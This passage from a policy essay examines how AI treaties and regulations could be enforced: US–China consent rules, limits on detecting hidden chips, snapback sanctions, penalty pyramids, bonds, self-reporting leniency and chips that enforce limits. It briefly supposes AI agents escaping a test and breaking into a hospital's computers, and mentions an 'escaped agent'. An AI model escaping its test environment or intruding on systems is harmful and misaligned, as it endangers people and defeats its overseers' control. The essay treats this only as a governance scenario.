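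The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. They might well agree about a small country that both could pressure. But if one of them were the suspect, it could veto the inspection, the finding of a violation and the call for sanctions, whereas the EU's deficit rules take away the accused government's vote.

The two could also disagree about evidence. Suppose American officials think there is a 70% chance that a third country has a hidden data centre, and Chinese officials put it at 30%. If both governments must agree to send inspectors, and each wants at least even odds first, there will be no inspection, although one would settle the disagreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, avoids this problem by letting a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of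 the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member is known to have requested one.

If both governments accept the evidence but one wants sanctions and the other wants only a protest, requiring consensus limits them to the protest. Adding members would make agreement even harder.

A member whose request is blocked could still impose its own sanctions, and Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking protective actions it considers necessary. So although the treaty requires joint consent for inspections and collective sanctions, in practice a single member could decide to use force. A government that couldn't get an inspection approved might turn to sabotage on weaker evidence than an inspection would have given it.

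### Whether worried leaders would enforce the treaty

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists weak enforcement among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. But he adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules against others. This is reasonable because the same fear would motivate both decisions, although the downsides of each are very different.

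Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that unrestrained development will cause a loss of 1,000, so preventing it is worth 100. The leader would sign a treaty that meant losing 30 by restraining domestic developers, and would accept a loss of 20 to force a small violator to stop. But stopping a nuclear power carries an expected loss of 150, which the leader would accept only if the chance of disaster were above 15%. A second leader who puts the chance at 5% would also sign, since 50 is more than 30, but would refuse to support any enforcement with an expected loss of 60. The two governments could agree on the whole treaty and then disagree about how to respond to the first serious violation.

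Leaders also change, and if each new American administration had an 80% chance of being worried enough to enforce the treaty, there would be only a 33% chance that five in a row would be. Officials and laws might carry the commitment from one administration to the next, but a treaty that worked could make the danger look imaginary. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran under a new president, less than three years after making it. Barnett himself warns that power may spread to countries aligned with neither the United States nor China, and that a war between the two would make talks nearly impossible while increasing the pressure to build more advanced AI.

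### Violations too small to find

Even states that are willing to enforce an agreement must first find violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of computing power at which a method of enforcement stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what monitored data centres do, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding chips that are already hidden. As dangerous models come to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips fails first.

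Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and that the length of training stays the same.

| Chips needed | What an outsider could notice | If needs fall 3 times a year | If needs fall 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | Now | Now |
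| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for the size of the building | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 6.3 years | 20 months |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, even if nobody is trying to hide them. They also can't rule out that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

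The proposed treaty would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. At half their rated speed, these would take about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ calculations, but 1,000 hidden chips would take just over three weeks. The draft limits special inspections to 20 a year in each country, so inspectors couldn't search every suspicious building. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, to delay the point at which its limits stop working.

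Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what governments should do after they detect a violation. But the breaking point weakens the threat of any punishment, because a state that expects its project to stay hidden has little reason to fear sanctions or sabotage. Rivals that know this have more reason to suspect one another.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two governments are still a long way from such a treaty. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but as of early December the talks are not known to have produced any limit on AI development,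 right of inspection or penalty.

The incident channel could still make a mistaken attack less likely. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could explain the break-in before Beijing treated it as sabotage. This would work only if Washington knew about the escape and Beijing believed the explanation.

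## Ways to make a reluctant enforcer's threat believable

A government that expects to hesitate over punishing a developer can make part of the decision in advance. For example, it can make a penalty automatic unless someone stops it, or take a deposit from the developer before any violation. Most of these measures strengthen only one part of the threat.

### Sanctions that return unless somebody objects

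When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them if Iran cheated, so the negotiators reversed the vote, much as the EU did for its deficit fines. Sievers and Daws (2020) explain this "snapback" in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*. Any party to the deal that believes Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments can notify the Council, which then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return, so a single permanent member can restore them by vetoing it.

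Under the Iran nuclear deal, a complaint first goes to a commission of the deal's members for up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025), so the whole process should take about two months. The UN Security Council's first sanctions on Iran took more than four years.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

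The snapback worked as its designers intended, because Russia and China couldn't stop the vote from restoring the sanctions. It was less successful as a deterrent. France's representative told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, the year after the United States left the deal. The three European governments began the dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended it without a deadline. They still hoped to save the agreement, which a snapback would probably have destroyed by restoring all the sanctions at once.

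Britain, France and Germany finally triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran because their power to do so was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain said they had offered to extend that deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran didn't meet those terms. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, so it is hard to tell what the threat of sanctions would have achieved alone.

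Russia and China deny that the sanctions ever came back. Russia argued at a Council meeting in March 2026 that the Europeans had lost the right to use the snapback by violating the deal themselves (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). It also says the underlying resolution expired in October 2025 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

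Russia and China have crippled UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee still had no chair that September, and that the two countries had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September, they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every country. France is considering how to enforce them, and one option is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea (The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)).

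The negotiators had reversed how the veto applied to the sanctions but left it unchanged for the people who monitor them. Sievers and Daws pointed out in 2020 that the resolution didn't explicitly settle who would manage restored sanctions. An AI treaty with a snapback should therefore appoint and fund its monitors from the start, though this wouldn't make an unwilling member stop selling chips to the violator.

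### Starting with a small penalty

An enforcer whose only penalty is ruinous will rarely impose it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if the company keeps resisting. Each step burdens the regulator little more than the one before, which makes it easier to take. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates, so a company can expect the pressure to ease if it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion would work best when companies knew that the regulator could eventually take a very severe step.

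The EU uses a short version of this pyramid against countries that tolerate illegal fishing. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)171* (2024) describes a first warning, the yellow card, which carries no penalty but starts a formal dialogue with an action plan. If the country doesn't improve, the Commission can issue a red card, and EU members must then refuse fish caught by its vessels. The Commission also proposes that the Council of the EU put the country on a list, which brings further measures such as a ban on using EU ports.

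| Position in January 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Warned since 2012 | 27 |
| Cleared without a ban | 14 |
| Still under a first warning | 6 |
| Banned | 7 |
| Banned and later cleared | 3 |

The three countries in the last row are also among the seven banned. The Commission had issued an eighth red card by April 2024.

About half of the countries therefore satisfied the Commission without a ban, although it later warned Ghana and Panama again. These warnings have a better record than the notices sent to American paper mills, which had no detectable effect without a fine. A fishing country knows that the next step is a ban and that it could lose access to a very large market.

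The biggest exporters had the most to lose, and South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and the Philippines all won clearance within four years. Most of the banned countries, such as Cambodia and the Comoros, sold Europe little fish. Sri Lanka, which sold Europe a good deal of tuna and swordfish, got its ban lifted after 20 months.

But the Commission may also be reluctant to ban large suppliers. Vietnam has had a yellow card since October 2017, and in August 2026 its government approved another action plan after a fifth EU inspection, according to *Vietnam targets removal of EU ‘yellow card’ on IUU fishing in 2026* (Huyền Vy, 2026). Vietnam can point to a real improvement. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam intensifies efforts to have EC’s IUU “yellow card” lifted* cites two cases of Vietnamese boats breaking the rules in foreign waters in the first three months of 2026, compared with hundreds a year before 2017,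 though these are the fisheries authority's own figures, published by a state news agency. The clearances are also imperfect evidence, because the Commission decides when a country has improved enough, and it can check new laws more easily than catches at sea.

The cards are also slow. Warnings that the Commission had lifted by August 2018 had lasted between 10 and 43 months, according to Popescu and Chahri (2017), whose figures include later updates. The first seven countries to receive a red card got it 12 to 29 months after their yellow card, and the eighth, Trinidad and Tobago, got it after more than seven years. An AI developer could release several models in that time, so an AI regulator would need steps with deadlines of days or weeks, and permission to skip the lower steps when a model is already causing harm.

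### Making refusal the default

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. If an official can't decide, the model stays unreleased, rather than continuing to run as it would while a shutdown order was undecided. Licensing also moves the decision to a time before the public depends on the product, when refusing is easier for the enforcer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes licences and built-in limits for AI chips, and compares such measures to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages.

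Boeing's history is some evidence that this works. Prosecutors spent years deciding what to do about the company, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could limit its production without a jury or a guilty plea. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency refused to let Boeing build more than 38 of the planes a month, and it didn't raise the limit until October 2025.

The Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A regulator that fears a conflict with a large company can approve too readily, and approval makes later punishment harder to justify. A licensing requirement also doesn't by itself stop a developer from secretly training a model without a licence. The regulator still has to find and punish that developer.

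Giving a decision to somebody who minds punishing less can also make it firmer. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government tempted to let prices rise should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. In the reputation model's terms, the government replaces a reluctant enforcer with a committed one. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers later found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no visible loss of growth. However, a public that hates inflation might be the cause of both the bank's independence and the low inflation.

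Independence protects an AI regulator from direct pressure by ministers, but the regulator may still hesitate for other reasons. Ireland's data-protection regulator is legally independent, yet its counterparts thought its proposed fines were far too small. Governments can also leave an independent agency short of staff.

Private lawsuits can make a threat believable even when officials are reluctant to enforce it, because no official has to agree to them. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who knows of a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed 979 such cases in the year to September 2024, a record at the time. The reward improves detection, and a case can continue without the government taking part, although the government can ask the court to dismiss it.

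If California's SB 53 gave whistleblowers 30% of the penalty, the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, because the law caps the penalty at $1 million. Some AI engineers earn more than that in a year, and they might never work in the industry again if they reported a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate whistleblower programmes as among the simplest ways to check compliance with AI rules, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

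Private enforcement also weakens assurance, because a regulator can promise to spare a developer that cooperates but can't make that promise for thousands of possible plaintiffs. A private plaintiff may also start a diplomatic quarrel by suing over a trivial violation, since the plaintiff bears none of the diplomatic consequences.

### Money posted in advance

A bond is a sum that a developer hands to a trustee beforehand and loses if it breaks the rules. Unlike with a fine, the money is certain to exist and nobody has to spend years collecting it.

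Suppose a developer could gain €300 million by skipping a safety test. Under an ordinary €1 billion fine, the authorities would detect the violation 40% of the time and punish a quarter of detected violations, three years later. Under a bond, the developer deposits €1 billion before training and gets it back a year later, with 4% interest, unless an independent inspector reports that it skipped the test. The detection rate is the same, but officials no longer have to start a case, so 90% of detected violations lead to forfeiture. The table assumes that the developer discounts future money at 10% a year and that the inspector wrongly fails 2% of compliant developers, compared with 1% wrongly punished under the fine.

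| | €1bn fine | €1bn bond |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the money after cheating | 10% | 36% |
| Chance of losing it after complying | 1% | 2% |
| Average cost of cheating | €75m | €395m |
| Average cost of complying | €7.5m | €74m |
| Difference | €67.5m | €321m |

The bond deters this violation and the fine doesn't, but most of the improvement comes from assuming that forfeiture follows almost automatically. If officials could block forfeiture and did so three times out of four, the difference would shrink to about €76 million.

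The honest developer's costs also rise roughly tenfold, mainly because it has €1 billion tied up for a year. A large company can bear that, but a new one may have to pay an insurer to post the bond for it. The insurer would have its own reason to check the developer's tests. If the gain from cheating were €1 billion, the bond would have to be about €3.1 billion. A forfeited bond should also go to someone other than the inspector's employer, so nobody involved in the decision profits from a finding of guilt.

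American mining and drilling companies have for decades posted bonds to guarantee that they will clean up their sites. When these bonds fail, it is usually because they are too small. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2018 bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. A company with an exhausted well may therefore save money by forfeiting the bond instead of cleaning up. Regulators set bond amounts under pressure from the companies that must post them, and they would probably face the same pressure if they required bonds from AI companies.

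### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

Leniency for self-reporting mainly addresses weak detection. Suppose 100 companies have each hidden an incident, the fine is €10 million, and the regulator can investigate ten companies a year. Each company has a 10% chance of being investigated, so its expected fine is €1 million. The regulator then offers a reduced fine of €900,000 to any company that reports its own incident.

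If 60 companies accept the discount and confess, the regulator can spread its ten investigations over the remaining 40. Their risk of being investigated rises to 25% and their expected fine to €2.5 million, so they have a much stronger reason to confess too. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an authority can offer such a discount without weakening deterrence, as long as the penalty for confessing is only slightly lower than the expected penalty for hiding.

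A bigger discount for reporting can remove a company's incentive to prevent incidents. Spending €700,000 on prevention is worthwhile if the company would otherwise pay €900,000 after reporting an incident, but not if reporting is free. Leniency also can't replace inspection. If the risk of discovery were only 1%, hiding an incident would have an expected cost of €100,000, and the regulator would have to waive almost the whole penalty for companies that report to get any reports.

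Letting people report without penalty can still make sense when the regulator wants to learn about honest mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

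The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes the names before analysing them. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the past five years.

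Pilots, controllers and others have submitted more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that assurance gets people to report problems. It is weaker evidence that reporting made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. A comparable scheme for AI would have to protect engineers as well as their employers. Pilots may also be more willing to report than AI companies, because they usually have no shareholders to consider and could die if a hazard goes unreported.

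Under a 1995 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a penalty if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. These limits are meant to prevent impunity.

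The legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel, who have studied this policy, found that plants were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action. Plants that reported violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and had better environmental results, and regulators inspected them less. In a study of plants covered by the Clean Air Act, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep such commitments if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat or had a poor record of compliance.

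Companies chose whether to report, so the better ones may have been improving anyway. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that self-reported violations tended to be less serious than those the EPA discovered itself, and often concerned paperwork. An AI developer might likewise report a late form but not an escaped agent. Still, Short and Toffel's results fit the theory well. Leniency seems to make inspections more productive, and works poorly where companies don't expect to be inspected.

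### Agreeing on a breach before it happens

Governments can also settle in advance what counts as a violation and what happens next, so that an argument over the rule doesn't become an argument over the country that broke it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run beforehand. A jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories, and can ask for access if something looks wrong. The two governments agree in advance what a serious breach is, and the response escalates in steps, for example from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets.

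A clear definition of a breach would have helped in the previous section's example, where American and Chinese officials disagreed about whether a third country had a hidden data centre. If the two governments had agreed that any site above a certain electricity use must admit inspectors within ten days, and that refusing was itself a breach, they wouldn't have needed to agree about what was inside. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. A clear definition also improves assurance, because a state knows what it must do to avoid a penalty.

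The Iran deal let a party trigger the snapback of sanctions if it believed there had been "significant non-performance", a term the deal did not define precisely. That made the snapback easy to trigger, but it also made it easy for others to dispute whether its use was legitimate.

Daley uses the nuclear test ban talks to show how hard it is to agree on precise terms. In early 1963, the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that year left out underground tests. Daley expects AI to be harder because data about a training run can also reveal commercial and military secrets. States that fear spying share less, and opponents of the agreement can use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. He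 suggests that scientists test monitoring methods together before governments harden their positions.

Agreeing on consequences also doesn't guarantee that a government will impose them. A government that has promised to suspend market access after a breach will still be tempted to call the breach a misunderstanding. The promise makes that more embarrassing, but the evidence about audience costs suggests that embarrassment isn't a very strong constraint. Daley's proposal also assumes that both countries want early warning of each other's progress more than they want to surprise each other. A country that expected a lasting advantage from a secret lead would have little reason to join.

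### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

If a chip can't run a forbidden computation, nobody has to decide whether to punish the attempt. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an additional processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In one version, the processor would only prove what the chip had been used for, and other governments would decide how to respond. In another, it would block certain computations, for example any training run above a set size unless the model had passed certain safety tests. In a third, each chip would need an operating licence regularly renewed by a government, which could disable missing chips by withholding renewal.

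Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard that rival states would need. Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could be the most accurate way to check compliance, but they list severe problems, including suppliers that other states don't trust. Millions of existing chips lack the extra processor. Chips also can't detect every dangerous use, because the same computation may help a vaccine maker or a terrorist.

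Even if the chips worked perfectly, the disagreement would only move to the people who set and change the rules. Under Aarne and Petrie's design, a chip accepts new rules only if all the participating states, or a large majority of them, have signed the update. Suppose there are seven states, and each supports an update with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all seven must sign, the update passes only 48% of the time. If any five are enough, it passes 97% of the time, but up to two states would be bound by rules they rejected.

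Updates would matter a great deal as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models that originally needed nine times the limit. A state that wanted weaker enforcement could get it by refusing to sign updates. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly learns how to defeat the restrictions and then blocks the update that would repair them, leaving it the only state free of the rules.

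For this reason, they think an agreement that relies on chips only for verification would probably be more stable. If one side catches the other cheating, it can abandon the limits immediately. With locked chips, the honest side would first have to work out how to unlock its own while the cheater extended its lead. This weakens the case for automatic enforcement between two rivals that could each retaliate. The problem matters less for enforcement against a small company or a terrorist group with a few stolen chips.

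Operating licences raise the opposite danger, that a government will use them against a critic or a trade rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so switching it off would require all of them to agree. This is a joint-consent rule, which again gives strong assurance but a weak threat. If a chip needed a licence from every state, any one of them could disable it alone. Engineers can build either system, but governments would have to choose one before the first dispute.

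| Device | Failure it mainly addresses | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback | Disagreement | Nobody triggers it, or opponents block the monitoring |
| Enforcement pyramid | Costly punishment and poor assurance | The enforcer stays on the lower steps |
| Licensing | Costly punishment | The regulator approves too easily, or developers work in secret |
| Independent agency | Costly punishment | The agency lacks staff or has its own reasons to hesitate |
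| Private lawsuits | Weak detection and disagreement | Rewards are too small, or nobody can promise leniency |
| Forfeitable bond | Costly punishment | The bond is too small, or officials block forfeiture |
| Lower penalties for self-reporting | Weak detection | Companies confess only minor violations, or confession costs too little |
| Protected incident reporting | Poor assurance and weak detection | People who might report don't trust the protection |
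| Breaches and consequences agreed in advance | Disagreement and poor assurance | Governments can't agree on the terms or won't apply them |
| Chips that enforce limits | Costly punishment | States disagree over updates, or somebody defeats the lock |
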